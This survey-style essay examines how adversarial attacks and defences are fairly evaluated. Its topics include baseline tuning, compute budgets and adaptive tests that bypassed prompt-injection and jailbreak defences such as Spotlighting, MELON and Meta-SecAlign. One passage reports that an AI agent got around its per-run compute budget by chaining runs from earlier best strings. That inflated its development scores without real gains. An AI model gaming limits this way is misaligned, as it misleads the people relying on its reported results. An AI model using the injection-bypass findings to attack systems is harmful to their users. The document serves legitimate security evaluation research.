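*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) checked published attacks against four conditions: the target isn't overfitted, the target performs competitively, the attack's guesses are reliable when the share of members is realistic, and the attack requires a practical amount of computation. No attack met all four. LiRA gave reliable guesses on most datasets but generally failed the other conditions. Computation is a particular obstacle for attacks on language models because training enough surrogates is often impractical, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out.

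*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) notes that even models that avoid overfitting can leak information about a small part of their training data. Scoring attacks at low false-positive rates has held up better than the original estimate of LiRA's strength. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) still scores its new attack this way, and claims a gain of over 25% in the true-positive rate over strong baselines.

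### Separating the model from the data

When both the model and the dataset change, a two-by-two design can show how much each contributes to the difference in results. Researchers train each model on each dataset and run the attack on all four combinations.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, on both LISA, a collection of American signs, and GTSRB, a collection of German ones. Earlier papers had paired each network only with the dataset it is named after. For each combination, Pavlitska and colleagues computed a subtle pattern for a stop sign, printed the altered sign and moved a camera towards it. The attack succeeded if the model classified the sign as one particular other sign.

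| Subtle attack | LISA data | GTSRB data |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 1.71% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% | 2.71% |

The other two cells show that most of the difference between 100% and 2.71% comes with the data. Changing the dataset lowers the success rate by 98 points for LISA-CNN and by 49 for GTSRB-CNN, while changing the network lowers it by 48 points on LISA and raises it by 1 on GTSRB. On average, the dataset accounts for about 74 of the 97 points and the network for about 23. A researcher who had only the usual pairings might conclude that GTSRB-CNN is much more robust.

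Those averages hide a difference between the datasets. The choice of network matters on one but hardly at all on GTSRB, possibly because success there is already close to zero and can't fall much further. A second attack, with a clearly visible pattern, left more room for success to fall.

| Visible attack | LISA data | GTSRB data |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 61.0% | 4.62% |

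Here the network makes a difference of 39 points on LISA and 35 on GTSRB, and the dataset makes a difference of 61 points for one network and 56 for the other. Each effect is almost independent of the other factor, so it makes more sense to speak of a single network effect and a single dataset effect.

A third network, CNN-STN, doesn't fit the pattern, because the visible attack never succeeded on the version trained on LISA and always succeeded on the one trained on GTSRB. The other two networks are therefore too few to show that training on LISA makes models vulnerable in general. The test also used printed versions of only one type of sign, so the results could differ for other signs.

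We also can't tell from this design which property of the data matters. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect dataset size, because their version of LISA has 6,834 images and GTSRB has 51,839. But LISA also has fewer classes (16 compared with 43) and different signs. One test of their explanation would be to train the same networks on a random 6,834 images from GTSRB. If size is the main cause, the attack should then succeed much more often.

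The same approach would help explain the reversal between FC and CP on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Researchers could train ResNet-18 and VGG16 on both datasets, after cutting the larger training set to the size of the smaller. With training sets of equal size, a fixed number of altered images is also a fixed fraction, so they wouldn't have to choose between the two budgets.

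## How much tuning and computing is a baseline attack owed?

Once a baseline attack runs correctly on the new model and data, researchers still have to choose its settings and how long to run it. Bad settings or too little time weaken a baseline just as a bug does. People disagree about how much work researchers should put into an attack they hope to beat.

### Published settings or tuned ones?

Many researchers run the baseline attack with its published settings. *RobustBlack* (2024), which runs transfer attacks against recent defences, kept most settings at the defaults in the attacks' repositories and libraries. Cinà and colleagues did much the same in AttackBench, partly because an outsider who adjusts an attack may misconfigure it.

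The main argument for published settings is that readers can check them. A reader can look up the step size in the old paper and see whether the new paper used it, but can't see how hard the researchers searched for a better one. Using published settings also keeps researchers from stopping the baseline's tuning just before it overtakes their own attack. And if an attack works only after a hundred trial runs, its users have to do those runs too. *SORA* (2026) applies similar reasoning to fast adversarial training, a way of training models on altered images that takes relatively little computation. If a fast method needs extensive tuning, users might as well go back to a slower, more reliable one.

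The argument for tuning a baseline is that its published settings were chosen for a different model. Researchers who keep those settings compare an attack developed on the current target with one developed on another. Some defaults were also chosen for a different attack. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) traces the customary ten iterations of transfer attacks to MI-FGSM, an early attack with momentum, and reports that later work adopted the number. In its tests of seven attacks, the best number of iterations and step size varied by attack.

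The customary ten iterations favour MI-FGSM over I-FGSM, the older version without momentum. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced MI-FGSM, tested both attacks with one to ten iterations. As the number rose, I-FGSM became steadily less successful against models other than the surrogate, while MI-FGSM stayed strong, so ten was the worst setting tested for I-FGSM.

Defaults can also mislead people who are testing a model's robustness. Many transfer attacks randomly resize the image at each step, which usually helps. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing can hurt when the surrogate is a robust model, so leaving it on can make the attack look weak and the target look safer than it is.

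Published settings are enough for the baseline if the claim is only that the new attack is a better recipe. To claim that the new attack breaks models the old idea couldn't, a paper needs a tuned baseline, because an attacker using the old idea would tune it too.

### What the best of 20 tries is worth

Suppose researchers try 20 configurations of their own attack, report the best and run the baseline once. Suppose also that the new attack is no better than the old one. For both, the average configuration succeeds 50% of the time, and success rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the rates are independent and normally distributed, the expected best of n configurations is

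E[best] = μ + σ · mₙ, with mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where μ is the average, σ the standard deviation, φ and Φ the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and the integral runs over all x. For n = 20, mₙ is about 1.87, so the best configuration is expected to reach about 61%.

| Configurations tried | Expected gain over the average, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
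| 2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 15.0 |

The new attack appears to lead by 11 points even though its underlying idea is no better. Even light tuning of the baseline removes much of this bias, because the first few tuning tries bring most of the gain. If the researchers had given the old attack five tries, the expected lead would have been about 4 points.

Real configurations seldom meet these assumptions exactly. Researchers usually test every configuration on the same images or prompts, so the success rates tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of rates has a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain from 20 tries falls to about 8 points. The normal distribution also fits poorly near 0% and 100%, since an attack that averages 95% can't gain 11 points.

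The formula gives the same gain whether the spread comes from better settings or from luck. If the settings cause the whole spread, the best configuration is stronger, and reporting it is fair as long as the baseline was tuned equally. If the spread is all luck, the gain disappears on fresh test data. If each accounts for half of the variance, half of the gain, or about 5.6 points, should remain.

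Scores on small test sets depend heavily on luck. If an attack succeeds half the time, its measured success rate on 70 prompts has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 70), or 6 points, from the choice of prompts alone. The best of twenty identical configurations, each tested on its own 70 prompts, would on average show the full 11-point gain by chance.

### Equal effort on separate data

An intermediate rule is to give every attack the same tuning effort, so that none benefits from having more tries. Researchers choose the settings on validation data, then run each attack once on test data they haven't used for tuning. This removes the part of the gain that came from settings doing well on the validation data by luck.

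*SORA* reports a practice close to this rule. By their own account, its developers spent at least as much time searching for settings for many of the baselines as they did for their own method. On one dataset they used published settings where available, and on another they did no additional tuning. They also warn that repeated tuning on a narrow range of datasets can overfit the test data even with a proper validation split. Researchers who resume tuning after a disappointing test result are in effect using the test data to choose the settings.

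"Equal" is also hard to define. Twenty trials may be plenty for an attack with one setting but far too few for an attack with eight. One trial of a slow attack may take as much computing as twenty of a fast one. Inventors also know which of their own settings matter, so an hour of their tuning improves their own attack more than somebody else's. The new attack has usually had some tuning before the comparison begins, because every version they discarded during development was also a trial.

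Computing time spent on tuning is probably the easiest measure to record and check, though it doesn't solve the problem of the head start. It is sensible to include the published settings among the candidates, since tuning can make an attack worse, and to report their result next to the tuned one. This takes one extra run and shows readers how much the tuning contributed.

### Iterations, passes and seconds

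Choosing how long to run each attack raises a similar problem. Papers on transfer attacks often give every attack the same number of iterations. Wang and colleagues still did so in 2026, using 300 iterations for targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong label, and the customary ten for untargeted attacks.

The amount of computation in one iteration can differ greatly between attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compares four attacks that run an inner loop within each iteration. All four improved considerably as the inner loop grew to about 15 rounds, and the paper uses 20. Over the customary ten iterations, that makes 200 rounds, compared with ten for I-FGSM, a difference that readers can't see in a table that lists "10 iterations" for both.

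Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes through the model. Their cap of 2,000 passes per image allows 1,000 steps for an attack that makes one pass of each kind per step. Passes used in restarts and internal searches also count toward the cap. A fixed budget can be incompatible with an attack's published settings, and this forced the main exception to their rule about default settings. Most versions of the CW attack take 10,000 steps by default and repeat this several times, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the whole procedure to fit the cap.

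Two attacks can rank differently by number of passes than by running time. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, the DDN attack and APGD both scored 92.9% for closeness to the best attack. APGD made fewer passes (about 1,530, compared with 2,000 for DDN) but took two and a half times as long (709 seconds, compared with 278). Running time is hard to compare across papers because it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code.

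The number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in a computation doesn't depend on the machine. A common approximation for language models is 2N operations per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass, where N is the number of parameters. By this approximation, 2,000 forward passes take 4,000N operations per token, while 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes take 6,000N. If the same ratio holds, a cap that counts all passes equally allows an attack that uses gradients 50% more computation than one that doesn't.

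*AdversariaLLM* records queries to the model, elapsed time and FLOPs, with separate totals for finding an attack prompt and for sampling the target's answers. GCG uses most of its compute to find the prompt, while Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered versions of a request, uses most of its compute to sample answers.

An invented example shows why the split matters. One attack makes 100,000 calls to find a string and then one call per request. Another does no search but makes 1,000 calls per request. For a single request, the first attack makes about a hundred times as many calls as the second. If the string works on 1,000 different requests, the first attack averages 101 calls per request, about a tenth as many as the second. The split also matters because the attacker may be able to search on a private copy of the model, where nobody limits the number of calls, but has to get the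 final answers from the provider.

### How a budget changes the ranking

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) proposes RAP, an addition to existing transfer attacks. RAP looks for altered images that still work after a further small change meant to counter the attack. The figures below are success rates for targeted attacks prepared on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3. Admix, the existing attack, mixes other pictures into the image when calculating the gradient.

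| Iterations | Admix | Admix with RAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 14.6% |
| 200 | 5.9% | 16.6% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 17.1% |

Admix alone does slightly better than Admix with RAP at ten iterations, though the difference could be chance. At 400 iterations, Admix with RAP is almost three times as successful as Admix alone. Of the six attacks tested, RAP helped none at ten iterations and five at 400. A researcher who ran RAP as a baseline with the customary ten iterations would conclude that it doesn't work.

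RAP also does extra work in each iteration, so comparing attacks at equal iterations favours it. Which attack wins at equal compute depends on how much extra work that is. If a RAP iteration took four times as much compute as a plain one, 100 RAP iterations would use as much as 400 plain ones, and RAP would win 14.6% to 5.8%. If it took forty times as much, RAP would get only ten iterations for the same compute and would lose 0.6% to 5.8%.

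In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found that comparing attacks by running time instead of iterations can reverse their ranking. They surveyed 164 black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the target, and ran some of them in a shared setup. At equal iterations, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of images. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough, which still took less time than 40 iterations of the Admix attack.

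They argue that fixing the number of iterations is unfair, because a real attacker wants the highest success rate for the time and money available. They recommend running each attack until its success rate stops rising, and using cost as the common basis for comparison.

That advice is hard to follow. In their tests, the altered images fooled the surrogate models almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising for several minutes. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten iterations and then fell, even though the attack's loss kept improving. An attacker who can't query the target wouldn't know when to stop. A researcher who picks the stopping point from the target's results is using information that the attacker wouldn't have under the threat model. Choosing the number of iterations on a separate validation model would avoid this, though the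 best number for one model may not suit another.

### Crossing curves

The limit on the size of the change can also reverse a ranking. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten attacks and found that some of their performance curves cross. For the attacks that use gradients, they plotted success rate against the size of the change. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, for instance, a momentum attack had a higher success rate than BIM at smaller sizes and a lower one at larger sizes, where both were close to 100%. Two papers that each test a single size can therefore rank the same two attacks in opposite orders, even if neither makes an error.

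Like AttackBench, they compare the areas under the curves, but build each curve from the attack's best result in each of several equal parts of the range. Suppose attack A succeeds 40%, 90% and 95% of the time at three sizes, and attack B 20%, 85% and 100%. A has the higher average, 75% to 68%, but B is the better choice for an attacker who can use the largest size. The area gives a fairer overall ranking, but readers still need the curves to see where each attack is better.

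Wu and colleagues also ask whether an attack should use one set of parameters for all sizes or the best set for each size. They choose the best set for each, because a real attacker could find it by practising on a simulation. That is a good reason, but it extends the problem of the best of 20 tries to every part of the curve. An attack tested with 50 sets of parameters will tend to have a higher curve than an equally good attack tested with five, so equal tuning effort is even more important here than in a test at one size.

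### Giving the baseline the same knowledge

Tuning a baseline can't make up for information that only the other attack uses. ODS-RGF, for example, queries the target repeatedly and uses four surrogate models to choose which changes to try. Its paper compared it with Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no surrogates.

Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of. They prepared altered images on the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images that failed.

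| Attack | Success rate | Average queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with surrogates | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as the published baseline but more than ten times as many as the improved one. The improved baseline is an adaptation of the published Square Attack, so someone who insists on faithful baselines could object to it. But the idea of combining the two steps came from a paper that came out before ODS-RGF, so the ODS-RGF paper could have included this baseline. The query counts also leave out the computation needed to prepare images on the surrogates, which could matter to an attacker with little computing power.

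A baseline that uses less information than the threat model allows can also be strong. Some services return confidence scores for only their top few labels. In one test where the target returned only its top label and that label's score, an attack that used only the label mostly beat two attacks that used the score. Researchers who considered only attacks designed for that setting would have missed the strongest one.

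### Old attacks tuned by machine

Software can now do much of the tuning. *Claudini* (2026) collected 33 published GCG-style attacks and compared two ways of improving on them. Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next, tuned 25 of the attacks with 100 trials each. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had access to the attacks' code and results, and wrote and tested about 100 new versions. Every run had the same FLOPs budget.

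The task was to make a model produce ten random tokens. The score is a loss that falls as the model gives those tokens a higher probability. The figures below are for target texts that neither search had used. The "best old attack" may differ between cells, except in the last row, which uses the single attack with the lowest average loss.

| Model | Best old attack, untuned | Best old attack, tuned | Claude's v53 | Claude's v82 |
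|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.17 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Average | 3.23 | 2.51 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

On average, Claude's best attacks led the best untuned attack by 1.38 and the best tuned one by 0.66, so about 48% of the lead remained after tuning. The paper's claim of a tenfold lower loss applies to the Qwen model and the texts used during development. On new texts and all five models, the loss was 26% lower than the best tuned attack's.

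The advantage also depends on the model. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, an untuned old attack beat both of Claude's attacks. This comparison favors the old attacks, because picking the best of 33 for each model after seeing the results is another case of taking the best of many tries. But even plain GCG, at 4.15, narrowly beat both of Claude's attacks on Llama-2-7B.

Optuna's results show why tuned attacks need to be tested on separate data. On Qwen, tuning lowered one attack's loss by 2.08 on the development texts but by only 1.57 on new ones, so about a quarter of the gain was overfitting. Optuna also tuned on Qwen alone, while Claude worked on three of the five models in turn, so Claude's attacks had a better chance of suiting more than one model. After tuning, the loss of ADC, an attack that searches over blends of tokens, fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen but rose on all four other models,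 and its average loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03. Of the 12 tuned attacks with results for all five models, nine improved on average and three got worse.

Tuning also changed the ranking of the existing attacks. Untuned GCG, from 2023, averaged 4.43, well behind the 2026 attack TAO at 3.26, but tuned GCG also reached 3.26. The equal scores don't mean that GCG is as good a jailbreak as the complete TAO, because *Claudini* removed the parts of TAO designed for jailbreaks to compare only the search methods.

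Claude's advantage was clearer in a more realistic test, where the attack hides an instruction in a document the model is processing. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore such instructions, at least three of the agent-written attacks succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best tuned older attack succeeded on 82%. The agent had developed its attacks on other models and tasks, so an 18-point lead over a tuned baseline is good evidence of a real improvement.

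The evidence from a third test is weaker. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which screens messages for other models, Claude's best attack reached 80% and the best old attack 47.5%. But *Claudini* lists no tuned baselines for this comparison, and its appendix gives 40% for an attack that its main table puts at 75%. The paper warns that untuned baselines can make a new attack look more novel than it is, and urges anyone proposing one to compare it with baselines that an agent has tuned or to tune it in the same way. Tuning might explain more of the 32.5-point lead than luck in picking the best of many attacks. Taking the best of 100 instead of the best of 33 adds only two or three points when the standard deviation is 6 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the lead.

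The agent also found ways around the budget. Late in one run, it searched for lucky random starting points and started each run from the best string of the previous one. No single run exceeded its FLOPs limit, but the final string took the computation of many runs to produce. The loss on the development request fell sharply, without a matching improvement on new requests. A person tuning by hand can do the same without noticing, for example by reusing a good starting point from an earlier session, so a per-run budget does little to limit the total computation behind a result unless every run starts from scratch.

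Most of Claude's versions only changed the settings of earlier ones, and most of its real progress came from combining parts of published attacks. For example, v63 joins ADC to a gradient-scaling trick from another old attack and retunes three numbers. It averaged 2.14, better than any old attack that Optuna had tuned. Whether v63 is a new attack or a well-prepared baseline is partly a matter of naming, but an agent can now produce something like it in about a hundred tries. To show that a new combination of old parts is worth publishing, a researcher would therefore need to beat combinations like v63 as well as each of the old attacks.

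## What is a fair attack when a defence is under test?

A fair test of a defence uses the attack that does the most damage to that defence, even if the attack would be useless against all others. A claim that a model is robust covers every attack the threat model allows, so one successful attack refutes it. Researchers can compare two attacks fairly by giving both the same tuning and computing time, but that rule doesn't work for testing a defence.

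If an old attack runs on the defended model without crashing but fails to fool it, the failure is only weak evidence that the defence works. The defence may be strong, or the attack may have relied on something that the defence changed. Carlini compares this kind of test to judging one cipher by the method that broke a different one.

For N test images and a set of attacks, the worst-case accuracy is

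R = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ I(f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ)

where f is the defended model, a(xᵢ) the image that attack a makes from image xᵢ, yᵢ the correct label, and I is again 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. An image counts as safe only if the model gets it right after every attack in the set. R can't be higher than the accuracy under the single most effective attack, which in turn can't be higher than the average over all attacks. No set contains every possible attack, so even R is only an upper limit on how robust the model really is.

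### The minimum and the average

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) lists the accuracy of eight CIFAR-10 models under eleven attacks that may change each pixel by up to 8/255. Four attacks had full access to the model under attack, four used images prepared on another model, and three could only query the model under attack. The table gives the average and lowest accuracy across the eleven attacks for seven of the models.

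| Defence | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES (trains on altered images) | 64.8% | 55.8% |
| PGD-AT (trains on altered images) | 60.8% | 48.3% |
| RSE (adds random noise) | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Convex (trains for a provable guarantee) | 43.8% | 32.9% |
| ADP (combines several varied models) | 38.8% | 2.4% |
| None | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG (compresses the image first) | 26.4% | 0.0% |

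RSE beats Convex by 7 points on average but loses by 9 on the minimum. A single attack leaves ADP with 2.4%, though it otherwise looks like a partial defence.

The undefended model averages 28% because four of the attacks used images prepared on another model, most of which failed to fool it. Without those four attacks, its average would be 3.1%. Adding weak attacks can raise the average, but adding any attack can never raise the minimum.

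DeepSec, the testing platform with the faulty attack code, ranked defences by their average score across attacks, including attacks from different threat models. A score of 60% meant that an attacker who picked a threat model at random (ℓ∞ with probability 50%, ℓ2 45%, ℓ0 5%) and then picked one of its attacks at random would fail 60% of the time. Carlini points out that no attacker would choose attacks this way.

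The ranking of two defences can also change with the attack's settings. On clean images, PGD-AT is more accurate than TRADES (87.3% compared with 84.9%). Against BIM with changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031), TRADES leads by 56.8% to 48.3%. Dong and colleagues found TRADES ahead against full-access attacks at a limit of 0.05 but behind at 0.15, so the order changes at least twice. They recommend that papers show the whole curve of accuracy against the limit, but both defences were built for a limit of about 0.031, so results at 0.15 don't count against the claims made for either defence.

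The type of attack matters even more. Against SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries, RSE keeps 78.7% accuracy and TRADES keeps 64.9%. Against BIM, RSE keeps only 23.5%. Dong and colleagues think RSE's random noise spoils SPSA's gradient estimates. They ran BIM with gradients averaged over the noise, an adjustment that makes sense only for a defence with random parts. If they had run BIM the same way on every defence, RSE would probably have looked more robust than it is.

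However, tailoring the attack to each defence makes defences harder to compare. If a team spends a month on defence A and a day on defence B, A may have the lower accuracy only because the team spent longer attacking it. Equal effort is a better standard than equal attacks, though effort is as hard to measure here as it was for tuning.

### Thirteen image defences

By 2020, most people who proposed a defence accepted that they had to design an attack against it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included such an attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. Using no new techniques, they got past thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested this way. They chose the thirteen in advance and reported on every one, so they didn't just pick the easy cases.

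The original tests had two recurring weaknesses. The first was needless complexity. In every case, the attack that succeeded was simpler than the one in the defence's own paper, and when a complicated attack fails it is hard to see why. The second, identified in five of the thirteen cases, was the wrong objective. These attacks were designed to increase a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have left the model's answer unchanged.

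Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences. One group never replied, and the others all accepted that the attacks worked. Most of the defences added no robustness, but the team says some version of the ideas behind them might still help. They object that nobody had shown this with a strong enough attack.

### Twelve language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of language-model defences are worse than tests of image defences were ten years earlier. Many papers only replay a fixed list of old attack prompts, or run a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adjusting it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each of twelve defences, most of which had published attack success rates near zero.

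Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text, such as a web page or e-mail, that the model reads while working for someone else. Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the injection defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as a calendar or a chat service. The fixed attack is a standard message that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack is an automated search that may query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario. The figures are attack success rates.

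| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

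Spotlighting marks which text the model may trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. The other four are separate programs that screen text for attacks.

The results for the remaining five defences were similar:

- **RPO**, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt: 98%.
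- **Circuit Breakers**, which trains the model against jailbreaks: 100%.
- **StruQ**, which trains it to keep instructions and data apart: success in every case tested.
- **MetaSecAlign**, another trained model: 96%, compared with 2% in its own paper.
- **Data Sentinel**, a detector that was said to miss almost no attacks: bypassed in every case.

On Gemini, the fixed attack (first row of the table) succeeded 30% of the time without a defence and 28% with Spotlighting, so even this weak test would have shown that Spotlighting hardly helps there. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. A paper that tested Spotlighting only on GPT-5 Mini could therefore have reported a perfect score that was not caused by the defence.

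Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences add no robustness to the undefended model. This fits their results for Gemini but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the adaptive attack's success from 75% to 47%. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a 28-point difference with 80 scenarios, although they ran the search only once per scenario and say that runs vary a lot. They expect that a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini.

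Whether those 28 points matter depends on whether the attacker's effort should count. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, as cryptographers do. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. But a company might reasonably want a defence that makes attacks slower or more expensive. On Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of queries the search needed to succeed from 13 to 46. However, it also cut the share of tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%.

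They also ran a public contest with over 500 participants, which shows the difference between an average and a worst case. On one version of Gemini, 11.1% of the submitted attacks succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON therefore did well on average, but one in 250 submissions still succeeded, and one success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of the twelve defences they tested because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. These systems plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, and the paper adds that they suit only some tasks. The twelve defences are therefore not a random sample. The results are strong evidence against the usual way of testing defences, but not evidence that every kind of defence fails.

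### Later tests

Fixed attacks are no more informative about newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models that browse the web on 1,024 tasks. Replayed attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When an attacker could revise the text over up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%, though some of that rise may come simply from making more attempts. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2 looked safer than Anthropic's Sonnet 5 against replayed attacks (0.59% compared with 2.05%), but after adaptation it was the weakest of the seven and Sonnet 5 was the strongest.

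*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the twelve defences on a small open model. For each defence, it reports the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one, which is the right summary for a worst-case claim.

The defences that have held up best so far rely on ordinary software outside the model to decide what to allow. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a system in nine configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in the application's code checked each answer before the user saw it, and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Guarding a known secret is probably an easy case, since developers can specify in advance what the filter should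 look for.

Progent is a more general defence of this kind. It checks every proposed action against a list of permissions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the standard attack's average success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the paper's own attack, designed against Progent, reached only 2.6%.

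An attacker who knows about Progent can still send the standard message, so this doesn't mean that knowing about the defence made the attacker weaker. Taking the better attack for each of the three applications tested gives an average success rate of 4.8%, which is higher than either headline figure. One of the three applications had a success rate of zero even without a defence, so it adds nothing to the comparison.

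Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one handmade attack, and they suspect that disguising the instruction also made the model less likely to follow it. They also work for a company that builds this type of defence. Progent's developers had earlier reported rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% under adaptive attacks on a stronger model. The two teams agree, but neither result establishes how Progent would do against a strong automated search.

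### Attacks that are unfair to the defence

So far the errors have mostly flattered the defence, but a tester can also treat it unfairly. DeepSec did both. It prepared its attacks on undefended models and replayed them against the defended ones, while describing the test as one with full access to the defence. This makes any defence look stronger. It also rebuilt some of the defences, and its version of PGD adversarial training, the method that Dong and colleagues call PGD-AT, differed from the original in at least three ways:

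| | Original | DeepSec's version |
|---|---|---|
| Loss computed on | altered images only | altered and clean images |
| Network | large | small |
| Training | 83 epochs | 20 epochs |

DeepSec then concluded that an older, weaker form of adversarial training worked better, contrary to earlier results. Carlini thinks the differences in the rebuilt version may explain this. A weak attack makes a defence look better and bad training makes it look worse, so nobody can tell from DeepSec's number how good the original defence was. New defences make the problem worse, because their inventors usually compare them with older ones and have the same motive to neglect rival defences as inventors of attacks have to neglect rival attacks.

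DeepSec also tested defences against attacks that they were never claimed to stop. PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is claimed to resist ℓ∞ changes below 0.031, but DeepSec tested it with ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks, and used ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere it allowed changes of 0.5, which are enough to turn any picture solid grey. A test outside the threat model can help someone decide whether to deploy a defence, but a failure there doesn't refute the original claim. Carlini asks testers to state when they have changed the threat model.

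Even experienced attackers make this kind of mistake. In 2024, a team including Carlini and Tramèr reported that an image defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere had almost no robustness. Fort (2025), a co-inventor of the defence, checked their code and explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each measuring the 8/255 limit from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total could reach 160/255, a clearly visible change.

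The team admitted the error and published a corrected test in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). Attacks that respected the limit still lowered the defence's accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. The original claim was therefore far too high, but the first refutation had also overstated the defence's weakness. The corrected test also shows why the worst case has to be computed image by image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 11.3% under one attack and 13.8% under another, but only 10.9% of images were classified correctly under both.

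Fort also complained that the first attack was run on a quick demonstration version of the defence. With a stronger version, he measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues point out that the larger models and their training code weren't public, so they had trained the defence with the official code. Both figures could be right, since they describe different models. But outsiders can only attack the versions they can get, so inventors who want their best version judged have to release it.

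He also questions whether all the successful attacks should count as errors. At a lecture, he showed two altered images and a short list of labels, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong label as the model. If an altered picture of a house really looks like a road, it seems harsh to count "road" as an error. Two images and a restricted choice of labels are weak evidence, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their altered images could be seen as matching the model's wrong label.

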